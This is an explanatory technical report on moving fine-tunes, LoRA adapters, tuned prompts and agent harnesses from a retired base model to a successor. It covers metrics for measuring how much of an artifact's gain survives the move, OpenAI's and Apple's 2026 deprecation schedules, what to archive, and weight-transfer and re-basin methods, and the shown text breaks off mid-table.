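# Moving fine-tunes, tuned prompts and agent harnesses from one base model to another

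## What is built around a base model, and how to measure whether it moves

A base model is the trained language model on which an organisation builds a product or an agent, before any customization. The term covers finished chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well as models fresh from pretraining. Few organisations use a base model unmodified. They train it further on their own examples, rewrite its instructions until the answers are right, describe their software to it so that it can call that software, and write the program that runs the whole system. An artifact is anything they make in this way to fit a base model, and much of the fitting is specific to one model.

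That becomes a problem when the model is no longer available. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) counts at least three changes to Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026. A user may also have to drop a model because it turns out to be unsafe or a government bans it. Whoever replaces the model has to find out which artifacts still work on its successor and how well, which requires a careful definition of "still work".

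### A support agent and its artifacts

An online shop might run a customer-support agent on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The shop could build on that model with a LoRA adapter trained on its past conversations, a tuned prompt, five tool definitions and a harness.

An adapter is a kind of fine-tune. A fine-tune is a base model that someone has trained further on their own examples, or the weight changes from that training. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so the result is as large as the base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the diff vector, which is the same size and contains every change.

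LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, stores a much smaller change. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, and each matrix W turns an incoming vector x into an output Wx. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze W and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product supplies a correction:

output = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number such as 16. The adapter holds r(d + k) numbers, while W holds d × k. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix at rank 16, that means 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. In practice, a constant scales the correction up or down. Chen and colleagues report that a rank-16 adapter on every projection of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has 17.4 million parameters. That is about 1% of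 the base model's 1.7 billion, and the file is 35 MB. One copy of the base model can serve many such adapters, and *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes service providers that manage thousands of them.

A tuned prompt is a set of instructions that a person or an optimizer has revised until it scores well on a test set with one model. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) shows a prompt before and after tuning. The task is to predict whether a short Python program will crash. The original prompt only asks for the prediction. The tuned one tells the model to trace the execution step by step, check the types of the inputs first, avoid silently correcting malformed input, and report the earliest failure. Each instruction addresses a mistake the model had been making. The shop's prompt will have lines with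 a similar history, such as an instruction to look up the purchase before promising a refund, which somebody added after the model had promised too many refunds.

A tool definition is the name, description and argument format (the schema) that a model uses to call a piece of software. The shop's five tools look up an order, search the help pages, change a delivery address, issue a refund and hand the conversation to a person. The refund tool's definition might contain the name `issue_refund`, a sentence on when to use the tool, and a schema that requires an order number and an amount. The model sees only this definition, not the code behind the tool.

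The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the code that runs the model as an agent. It feeds the model its instructions, executes the tool calls that the model writes, and decides what stays in the context, the text that the model has in front of it at each step. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, divide this work into six parts:

- assembling the context
- handling tools and retrieval
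- setting the length and randomness of the output
- ordering the model calls
- keeping memory between calls
- turning raw output into a final answer

In the shop's agent, the harness summarizes long conversations, retries failed order lookups, and blocks refunds above a set limit. Sources differ on what the harness includes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the loop, the tools, context management and guardrails, while *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also includes the prompts. Someone replacing a model will find it more useful to consider prompts, tool definitions and code separately, because each can work well or badly on the new model regardless of the others.

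### Failing to load and failing silently

Artifacts fit a model in two quite different ways, and the difference decides what a user sees when a move goes wrong.

An adapter or a diff vector applies to specific weights in one network. A and B are sized to fit one matrix in one layer, and the new model may have no such matrix. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, all with ordinary attention. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24, and 18 of those use linear attention, a cheaper mechanism with different projections. As Chen and colleagues point out, the old adapter cannot load on the new model.

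Developers on Apple's platforms have run into this failure. Each version of Apple's adapter training toolkit contains model files for one range of operating-system versions. In August 2025 a developer on Apple's forum reported that an adapter had trained without trouble but then refused to load, with the message "Adapter is not compatible with the current system base model". Such a failure is inconvenient but hard to miss. By June 2026, a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* had announced that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27.

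An adapter depends on the old model's internal coordinates as well as its dimensions, because training chose the numbers in A and B to correct Wx for the vectors x that the old model's layers produced. If the developer trains the base model further and keeps the architecture, the adapter still loads without an error, but each layer now passes it different vectors. Chen and colleagues copied adapters that had learned how individual users tag films to a refreshed version of Qwen3-4B. The adapters were 7.2 percentage points less accurate than they had been on the old model, and 18 of 19 users got worse results. Xu and colleagues kept training a Llama model on new text and found that the old adapter still beat having no adapter, but performed worse than it had on the original model.

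Despite its name, a soft prompt also belongs with the weights, because it consists of trained vectors instead of words. Those vectors have meaning only in the model they were trained with. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) tested applying soft prompts directly to another model and concluded that they do not transfer this way.

Ordinary prompts, tool definitions and harnesses always load on a new model, because they are text and code and a language model accepts any text. But they assume that the model has certain habits. Engineers at Anthropic describe "context anxiety", in which some models start to wrap up their work early as they near what they take to be the limit of their context. One remedy is a harness that clears the context and starts afresh. On a model without this habit, the same code may discard useful context with no benefit. More generally, Anthropic says that harnesses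 embody assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

The damage can be hard to notice. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took system prompts optimized for one model and gave them to others on a test of logical inference. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and about 90% of the individual answers were the same as under the recipient's own starting prompt. A prompt that works well on one model can still harm others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse. Such failures produce no error message, so the shop's agent would go on answering customers a little worse than it could, and only a test would reveal the problem.

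### Four scores

What should such a test compare? The obvious comparison is between the old system and the new one, but it mixes two things, the quality of the new model and the fate of the artifact. Separating them takes four scores on the same test set:

- **old**: the old model with the artifact made for it
- **bare**: the new model without the artifact
- **moved**: the new model with the old artifact, unchanged
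- **remade**: the new model with an artifact made for it

On the new model, the old artifact is worth whatever it adds to the bare score, which is moved − bare. An artifact made for the new model would add remade − bare. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the gain kept:

share of the gain kept = (moved − bare) / (remade − bare)

A share of 100% means that remaking the artifact would add nothing. A share of 0% means that the moved artifact is no better than having none, and a negative share means that it is worse than having none. Faisal and colleagues report that a tuned prompt made for another model added 1.3 points on average, while one made for the model itself added 3.5. The share kept is 1.3 / 3.5, or 37%, and a user who moves the prompt without remaking it misses out on 2.2 points.

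Few published experiments include all four numbers. Chao, Tan and colleagues (2026) give them in *MoHA* for agents that answer questions about long videos. They started three models on the same simple harness, adapted it to each model separately, and then swapped the adapted harnesses between models. The film-tagging experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to including all four numbers.

| Artifact and move | Old | Bare | Moved | Remade | Share kept |
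|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video harness, Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.5 | 51.1 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 77.3 | 14% |
| Video harness, GPT-5.5 to Qwen3.5-27B | 77.3 | 53.9 | 50.4 | 65.2 | −31% |
| Personal adapter, Qwen3-4B to its refresh | 58.9 | 44.5 | 51.6 | 58.3 | 51% |

The meaning of "bare" has to be chosen for each case. For the videos, it means the simple harness that every model started from, because an agent cannot run without a harness. For the film tags, it means a general tagging adapter with no personalization. A different starting point would give a different share, so the shares in the table can be ranked against each other only roughly.

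In the first row, moving the harness from the small Qwen model to GPT-5.5 raises accuracy from 51.1% to 67.7%, but nearly all of that gain comes from the better model, which reaches 66.2% with the starting harness. The old harness adds only 1.5 points, while one made for GPT-5.5 adds 11.1. A team that compared only the scores before and after the move would probably consider it a success. In the second row, the old harness lowers the new model's accuracy. Comparison with the old score also shows that even a remade harness leaves the new system 12 points below the old one, so no amount of work on the harness, at least by this method, would close the gap.

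### Why "it improved" is not enough

Many papers on transfer report only that an artifact made for one model improved another. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), an automatic procedure developed a harness with GPT-5.4. The experimenters then froze the harness and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the success rate was 73.8%, up from 70.0% with a starting harness that offered only a command line. The paper takes this as a sign that the procedure had found reusable engineering improvements rather than fixes for one model. That may be right, but the two scores don't show how much of the possible gain carried over. If the same procedure run on Sonnet would have reached 74%, the frozen harness kept 95% of the gain, but if it would have reached 85%, the harness kept only about a quarter. Huang and colleagues likewise compare each new model only with its own base setting. Their average rise of 9.8 points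 in task success is good evidence that the harness is worth carrying over, but it cannot show that nothing was lost in the transfer.

The remade score depends on how well somebody did the remaking. Wang and colleagues improved harnesses for agents that fix bugs in real software. From a starting score of 34.0%, an existing optimizer reached 39.2% and their own reached 42.3%. An old harness that scored 36% on the same test would have kept nearly two fifths of the gain measured against the existing optimizer, but only a quarter measured against theirs. A poor attempt at remaking therefore makes the old artifact seem to keep more of the gain. The remade score is also not strictly a ceiling, although *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* calls a prompt tuned on the target model an "upper bound". On short videos, Chao and colleagues found that a harness adapted jointly to all three models beat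 the one adapted to GPT-5.5 alone, by 81.4% to 78.8%, so a share above 100% is not necessarily a mistake.

The share is less reliable when the remade gain is small, because that gain is its denominator. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same training run for the same user, the two accuracies differed by two to three points on average, so they average over 19 users and four splits of the data. If a team tests one adapter once and finds that remaking it adds three points, that gain could be mostly variation between runs, and a percentage computed from it will look far more precise than it is.

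All four scores are averages, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. A negative flip is a test case that the old system got right and the new system gets wrong. In the film-tagging refresh, retraining brought accuracy back to 58.3%, close to the original 58.9%, but the retrained adapters failed 17% of the test cases that had previously been answered correctly.

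## Listing what depends on the model and what to save before it is retired

A team needs the old system's answers to count negative flips, and it can't collect those answers or the old score once the provider has switched the old model off. So a swap has to start while the old model still runs. The team lists every artifact, records the exact model version each one fits, finds out when that version shuts down, and saves what a rebuild will need.

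### Finding everything that depends on the model

Large organisations often don't know which agents and components they have. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, describes companies that build thousands of agents, have no settled way to classify them or their components, and aren't sure what they need to migrate.

The provider's usage records show which models an organisation calls and with which keys, so they are a good place to begin. The technology site Digital Matters, in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), advises website owners to start with these records and then search their code for model names. A code search can miss models, because many website plugins store the choice of model as a database setting. Someone also has to review the results, because a search for `gpt-4o` finds speech models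 such as `gpt-4o-transcribe`, which have their own shutdown dates.

The inventory should record each model's name as exactly as possible, along with the date of the last tuning. `gpt-4.1-mini` is an alias that points to a dated snapshot such as `gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14`, and a provider can point an alias at a different model. OpenAI does this regularly with `chat-latest`, which follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a release of that alias in May and updates in June, August and October, so a prompt tuned on it in June may have been running on a different model by autumn. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. In September OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

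Fine-tunes are easier to trace because OpenAI includes the base model's snapshot in the fine-tune's name, as in `ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14` followed by the customer's details. The training job's record contains the training file's ID, the number of passes over the data, the batch size and the random seed. Those settings show the next person what worked, but they are only a starting point on another base model.

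Some entries will need far more time than others. Kimberly Bloomston, chief product and technology officer of the sales-software company 6sense, told IT Brew that the hardest elements to switch are fine-tuned models, embeddings and vector indexes, prompts fitted to one model's quirks, and evaluation history. 6sense keeps all of them to a minimum. This is one company's experience, not a measurement, but it fits how these components work. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text so that similar texts get similar numbers, and a vector index stores those lists for searching. If the shop's help-page search runs on embeddings, a new embedding model will produce numbers that can't be compared with those in the old index. The shop will have to process every page again, so it needs the original pages as well as the index.

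### OpenAI's shutdown schedule

Once the versions are known, the next step is to look up each one's shutdown date. OpenAI calls a model deprecated from the day it announces the retirement, but the model keeps working until its shutdown date. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's deprecations page, and the count for 23 October comes from Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026).

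| Date | What OpenAI did or plans to do |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Announces the end of self-serve fine-tuning and closes it to organisations that have never used it |
| 3 June 2026 | Announces the end of stored prompt objects, the Evals platform and Agent Builder |
| 2 July 2026 | Closes fine-tuning to organisations that have not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 14 October 2026 | Announces the end of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |
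| 23 October 2026 | Shuts down seventeen model identifiers, six of them for fine-tuned versions |
| 30 November 2026 | End date for prompt objects, Evals and Agent Builder |
| 6 January 2027 | Stops all remaining customers from creating fine-tuning jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Shuts down the four models announced on 14 October, with every fine-tune built on them |

The last two dates leave very little time to use a newly fine-tuned model. In July, a developer posting in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* listed the chat models that would remain after the shutdowns announced by then. The list marks four of them as open to fine-tuning, and OpenAI will shut down those four base models on 14 January. A customer who finishes a training job on 5 January will be able to use the resulting model for nine days.

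Customers who planned ahead could easily have moved to a model that would soon be retired too. On 7 October Digital Matters counted roughly ten weeks between the October shutdown and the end of new training jobs, when a team could retrain its fine-tune on a base model that OpenAI still supported. A week later OpenAI announced that it would retire those base models as well. A team that had just moved a fine-tune from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 would have to replace it again by mid-January.

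OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna in place of all four models, but customers almost certainly can't fine-tune it. OpenAI released it on 22 September, and Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that the company had ruled out adding new models to the fine-tuning platform during the wind-down. OpenAI's pages for the previous Luna (*GPT-5.6 Luna*) and the larger model in the new family (*GPT-6 Astra*) both list fine-tuning as unsupported. Customers lose their fine-tunes and, as Digital Matters concludes, have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on.

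The rule that a fine-tune stops with its base is also stricter than OpenAI's earlier practice. When OpenAI announced the retirement of two GPT-3.5 snapshots in 2023, it exempted customers' fine-tunes of them. The base models shut down in September 2024, but according to the forum developer's list, their fine-tunes had until 23 October 2026. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page still included the old exemption under its original date, so a hurried reader could mistake it for current policy. The inventory should therefore record the shutdown date for the specific fine-tune, and someone should check that date again every few weeks. A short script can do this, because OpenAI's list of models now includes a `shutdown_date` field.

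### Three months' notice instead of six

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models. It gave six months for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the last weeks of that shorter period fall over Christmas and New Year.

The policy allows shorter periods. Specialised variants, such as the Codex models for programming, get at least three months, preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any period. But the notice of 14 October mentions none of these exceptions. Digital Matters found no reason in it, and OpenAI's changelog has no entry for that day. On 4 December, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the shutdown in its January calendar, alongside the retirement of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

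Some customers had counted on the longer period. In May a developer in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, reassured a worried user that GPT-4.1 would probably get six months. It is safer to plan for three months and to ask OpenAI's sales team early about dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. This is the only extension OpenAI mentions, and the company offers it only "in some cases".

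### Why OpenAI ended fine-tuning, and who objected

OpenAI gave its reason in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. It wrote that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so it sees fewer cases that require fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, largely agrees. Abdullin thinks fine-tuning works but costs too much and carries too much risk compared with managing the context well and using the latest models. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems, sees a few firms training models more than ever while everyone else improves the harness.

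Developers with working fine-tunes were less pleased. When OpenAI announced the October shutdowns, one urged the company in the thread *Deprecation notice* to keep the fine-tuned models "that many of us spent disproportionate amounts of time tweaking". Another said they would rather move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models than fine-tune with OpenAI again. After the May announcement, a user with a fine-tune on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing time had been wasted. In a third thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer suspected that OpenAI was saving money in a way that weakened the main appeal of its services.

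Both sides may be right about different customers. OpenAI's reason concerns demand for new fine-tunes. It is little evidence of whether a prompt on GPT-6 Luna can match a particular fine-tune that a business already depends on, and none of these comments is based on such a comparison. Prompting can also be slower. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* guide recommends an adapter when a prompt would otherwise need long examples in every call, because the adapter cuts the delay. A team that still has a test set can settle the matter for its own task by giving the new model a good prompt and comparing its score with the old model's.

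That last condition was in doubt for some of OpenAI's customers. A prompt object is a prompt that OpenAI stores under an ID for an application to call, Evals holds test cases and the rules for grading them, and Agent Builder holds the design of an agent. A customer who used all three had left the tuned prompt, the tests and part of the harness on OpenAI's servers. According to the August version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing evaluations would become read-only on 31 October and all three products would shut down on 30 November, about six weeks before GPT-4.1 was due to shut down. OpenAI tells customers to move prompts into their own application code, tests to a tool called Promptfoo, and agents to its Agents SDK or ChatGPT Workspace Agents.

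### Apple's adapters

In its guide, Apple warns of "steep requirements" for training adapters and for retraining them when the operating system changes. A developer needed 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one, and had to train a separate adapter for each version of the toolkit. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB, so Apple advised keeping them on a server and having each phone download the one that fitted its system. It also advised developers to have a standard evaluation process they could repeat for every adapter and model version.

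A developer who followed this advice could reuse the same examples and tests for each new base model. That routine no longer works from OS 27 on, according to Apple's reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*. An app that has to run on both OS 26 and OS 27 can keep its adapter on OS 26 but needs a replacement on OS 27, such as a prompt with tool calls or a fine-tuned model on a server.

The examples are still useful for either replacement, as training data or as tests, but they may need to be converted to a new format. Apple changed the data schema between the first two beta versions of the toolkit, so it is wise to keep the examples in a plain form that a script can convert.

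### Other terms, and weights that a user can keep

Retirement terms differ between providers even for the same model. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, keeps a generally available model for at least 12 months after launch, gives existing customers another six, and announces the retirement at least 60 days ahead, according to *model retirements*. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice but guarantees no minimum lifespan, whereas Azure customers can work out a model's earliest possible end date on the day it launches.

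Azure also puts fine-tuned models on a different schedule from their base models. In May 2026 Microsoft's *fine tuning overview* still listed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as available for training, along with open-weight models such as Llama and Phi. A team that still has its training examples could ask whether Azure will train the same base model on them again, and how long it will run the result. That might give the team more time to prepare a proper replacement.

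If a shop has its own copy of an open-weight base model and its adapter, it can keep running them after the developer stops supporting the base model or removes it from the web. The shop must keep the weights, the tokenizer (which turns text into the model's input units) and a working version of the software that serves the model. It must also pay for hardware or find a host. If the host drops the model, the shop can take its files elsewhere, as long as the host lets it have them. Nscale's *Fine Tuning* documentation, for example, describes a command that downloads the weights of a customer's fine-tuned model. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, can reach their fine-tunes only by name, through its API.

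Customers who leave OpenAI may need to make few changes to their training scripts. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* shows how to run training jobs on Amazon's cloud with OpenAI's own programming library. Carlsson advises customers to agree on exit terms before they need to leave, by writing into the contract how far they can take their data, models and agents out of the provider's system.

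### What to save

Had the shop built its support agent on GPT-4.1 mini, it would need to have these items in its own storage before 14 January:

| Save | Use in the rebuild |
|---|---|
| Training examples with their labels | Training a new fine-tune |
| Examples held back from training | Testing the old and new systems fairly |
| Outputs of the complete old system | Measuring the old score and negative flips |
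| Test cases, expected answers and grading rules | Scoring every candidate in the same way |
| The prompt, with the reason for each rule | Deciding which rules the new model needs |
| Tool definitions and logs of their calls | Checking that the new model calls the tools correctly |
| Harness code, with the reason for each workaround | Deciding which workarounds to remove |
| Original texts behind any search index | Building a new index |

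Collecting the old outputs is the most urgent job because it has a fixed deadline. The shop should run its test cases and a sample of recent customer questions through the complete agent, and store the tool calls along with the final replies. It can't rely on the provider's logs, since by default OpenAI keeps responses from its main API for only 30 days, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. It's better to run each case several times, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. With only one stored answer, some of that variation will later look like a negative flip.

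The same guide advises setting aside part of the data before training, as a control. That split should stay fixed through the swap. If held-back examples end up in the new model's training data, the remade artifact will score too high, and the old one will look worse than it is. Bloomston says a bank of such tests at 6sense turns a model swap "from a leap of faith into a regression test", a routine check that nothing that used to work has broken.

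The reason for a prompt rule is easy to record when someone writes the rule and hard to reconstruct two years later. The shop's rule about looking up a purchase before promising a refund may be unnecessary on a new model, but its rule against discussing one customer's order with another is company policy and has to stay with any model. Without a note, nobody can tell which rule might be safe to drop, so the cautious choice is to keep both. The most useful note is the failed conversation that led to the rule, because the shop can replay it on the new model without the rule and see whether the mistake comes back.

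Labels are the most important thing to save for the fine-tune. A label is the correct answer attached to a training example, here the reply that a good support agent gave to a customer. The simplest way to repair a fine-tune is to train the new base model on the same examples, as Chen and colleagues did for the film tags. This requires the original labels, because nobody can recover them from an adapter.

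If the labels are gone but the old model still runs, the shop can have it answer a new set of questions and train the successor on those answers, which is a form of distillation. The successor will then learn the old model's mistakes along with its skills, and a test set made from the same answers will count those mistakes as correct. Distillation is no longer possible after the shutdown. Some methods transfer an adapter's changes by working on the weights, but a customer of a closed model never had the weights, so the shop would have to pay people to write the answers again.

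The labels take very little storage by comparison. OpenAI suggests starting a fine-tune with 50 well-made examples, and even several thousand support conversations make a small text file. Privacy is more likely to be the obstacle, because the conversations contain customers' names and addresses and the shop may have promised to delete them. In that case, the shop can remove the personal details and keep the questions and answers, but it has to do so before the deletion date.

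## Moving a fine-tune to a new model with the same architecture

A team that has kept its labels can retrain its fine-tune on any new base model that allows training. If the new model has the same architecture as the old one, the old adapter or diff vector still has the right dimensions, so the team can also add it to the new weights and test the result. This takes much less compute than retraining.

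How well a fine-tune works on a new model with the same architecture depends on where the new weights came from. Some developers continue training the old model on new text, so the weights move gradually away from their old values. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen2.5-7B as a continuation of Qwen2-7B in this way. Other developers keep the architecture but start again from random weights. An old fine-tune loads on either kind of model, so the user has to check the release notes to find out which kind it is.

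### Adding the old difference

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested the simplest method on Meta's Llama models. They added the diff vector of an old fine-tuned model to a new base model:

new fine-tuned model ≈ new base + (old fine-tuned − old base)

For a LoRA adapter, the weight difference is the product BA, so no subtraction is needed. In the main experiment, the diff vector contained all the weight changes Meta made to turn the pretrained Llama 3.0 8B into the chat model Llama 3.0 8B Instruct. The group added this vector to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The "remade" column shows Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for comparison.

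| Test | Old | Bare | Moved | Remade | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 78% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 34% |
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 82.4 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 114% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | −28% |
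| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 106% |

The shares vary widely, and the old scores help explain why. On five of the six tests, the moved system is within 1.3 points of the old one. Meta's fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 was apparently much better at mathematics, since moving its diff vector back to Llama 3.0 raised the MATH score to 44.7%, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3.0 Instruct. The low share on MATH therefore probably reflects a weaker old fine-tune more than a loss in the transfer. Copying a fine-tune roughly preserves the old system's performance, and a user who wants better performance has to train.

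*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) applied the same method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama models and reached about 95% of the performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct. The 95% is a ratio of raw scores, which makes a transfer look better than the share of the gain it keeps. Averaged over the table above, the moved 8B model reaches 92% of the remade model's score, but the bare model already reaches 69%, and the transfer keeps 75% of the gain.

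Lin and colleagues also tested fine-tunes that were narrower than Meta's and closer to those most companies make. They trained Llama 3.0 Instruct on roughly 15,000 examples in each of three languages, then moved each diff vector to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a knowledge test in the same language, the new model's score rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy, but slipped from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala. Llama 3.1 without a fine-tune was already better in Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, which scored 29.0%, so the fine-tune was no longer worth moving.

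### How far the base model has moved

To find out where the method breaks down, the same group used OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from the middle of its training. Three of the five checkpoints they chose come from the main pretraining. The other two come from a shorter second stage on better and more scientific text. The group trained every checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and then exchanged the diff vectors. These are the GSM8K scores of the final checkpoint:

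| Diff vector added to the final checkpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| From 300,000 steps into pretraining | 19.6 |
| From 600,000 steps into pretraining | 17.3 |
| From the end of pretraining (929,000 steps) | 70.3 |
| From 6,000 steps into the second stage | 77.1 |
| Made for the final checkpoint (12,000 steps) | 75.5 |

The most recent diff vector did slightly better than one made for the final checkpoint, and the one from the end of pretraining kept about half of the gain. The two oldest made the model much worse. Fine-tuning had brought the 600,000-step checkpoint to 50.7%, but adding its diff vector to the final checkpoint cut accuracy from 65.5% to 17.3%. All five checkpoints come from a single training run, so copying a fine-tune can fail even when the new model descends from the old one.

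Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to linear mode connectivity. Two models have this property if every weighted average of their parameters also performs well, which suggests that both lie in the same region of low error. They also conclude that stronger base models make better use of a moved fine-tune. That is harder to tell from these data, because the two strongest checkpoints are only 6,000 steps apart, while the three weak ones are about 300,000 steps apart.

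Some independent evidence suggests that distance matters. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026), a study of transfer between two types of language model, found that continued pretraining changes the weights far more than post-training does. Continued pretraining may therefore take a model out of the region where adding weights works best.

### Simulated updates and real releases

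Suitable pairs of real models are rare, so researchers often make the updated model themselves. *PortLLM* (Khan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B further on OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and copied adapters from the original model to the updated one. On seven tests, the copied adapters gave between 87% and 132% of the gain from retrained ones. On GSM8K, the updated model scored 15.2% without an adapter, 41.3% with the copied adapter and 35.0% with a retrained one. Merging an adapter took 30 seconds on one GPU, while training one took 40.65 GPU-hours.

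The group's explanation is that the old and retrained adapters differ very little compared with the model's weights. This is weak support, because an adapter is itself a very small change to those weights. A better test would compare the difference with the size of the adapter.

Gu and colleagues used real releases and got much worse results. They trained LoRA adapters for mathematics on Qwen2-7B and copied them to Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.0% to 40.0%, while an adapter trained on the new model reached 84.9%. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 39.5% between two versions of InternLM. The outcome depended on the task, though. A programming adapter copied between the same two Qwen models scored 75.6%, slightly more than one trained on Qwen2.5-7B.

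The result can also depend on the kind of question within a task. On eight tests of common sense, the copied adapter averaged 69.1%, down from 84.1% on the old model, and two of the tests account for nearly all the loss. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, the copied adapter scored 18.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Gu and colleagues don't give scores for the new model without an adapter, so we can't calculate what share of the gain was kept or tell whether the mathematics adapter was worse than no adapter.

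They trace the damage to the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's knowledge. Activations in these layers differed between the two versions, while those in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, stayed similar. Their remedy, Trans-PEFT, randomly switches off parts of the feed-forward layers while the original adapter is being trained, so that the adapter relies on them less. An adapter trained this way on Qwen2 scored 84.6% on GSM8K when copied to Qwen2.5. Trans-PEFT can't fix an adapter that has already been trained, but a team that has to retrain anyway could use it to prepare for the next model change.

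The update that Khan and colleagues simulated was probably much milder than a real one, which would explain why copying worked so well. In most of their experiments, the update was itself a rank-64 LoRA adapter trained on a single dataset. Copied adapters also helped after an update that changed all the weights, but it used the same training data. A developer preparing a release may train on far more text of many kinds, then redo the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which these simulations leave out. The results show that copying can work after a small change, but they are poor evidence about the next release of any particular model. The film-tagging adapters of Chen and colleagues, which lost 7.2 points when copied across a same-architecture refresh, fall between the two sets of results.

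### When features are stored in a different order

Another problem arises if the developer started again from random weights, as a very small adapter can show. Let A = [1 0] and B = (1, 0), and suppose the adapter's input in the old model is x = (3, 1). Then Ax = 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3, and the adapter adds BAx = (3, 0) to the layer's output.

Now suppose the new model learned the same two features but stores them in the opposite order. For the same text, x is (1, 3). The old adapter reads the wrong feature, so Ax = 1 and it adds only (1, 0). Reordering A to [0 1] gives Ax = 3 again and restores the correction (3, 0). If the new model had also swapped the order of its outputs, B would need reordering too.

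Training doesn't fix this order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. Even ten units have 3.6 million possible orders, so two training runs from different random starts are very unlikely to end up with the same one.

Re-basin methods search for the reordering that best matches one model to another. The name refers to the low-error region, or basin, around a trained model. Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth and colleagues published in 2023, compares the weights directly. Each row of a weight matrix computes one feature, so two rows with similar numbers probably compute similar features. The method pairs rows of the old matrix with rows of the new one to maximize their total similarity. But reordering one layer's outputs also reorders the next layer's inputs, and finding the best order for all layers at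 once is computationally intractable. Git Re-Basin therefore finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next, and repeats until the orders stop changing.

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani et al., 2025) adapts the idea to transformers. Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads that work in parallel, and a reordering that mixes units from different heads breaks the layer. The paper's method, TransFusion, first matches whole heads and then reorders units only within each matched pair. It also keeps the order consistent wherever the transformer adds a layer's input to its output. It then applies the reordering to the diff vector and adds the result to the new model. This requires no training data, and the reordering only has to be found once for all fine-tunes of the same base model.

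The group tested TransFusion on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The versions have the same architecture but were pretrained on different data.

| Image test | Bare | Diff vector added as it is | Diff vector reordered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.0 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
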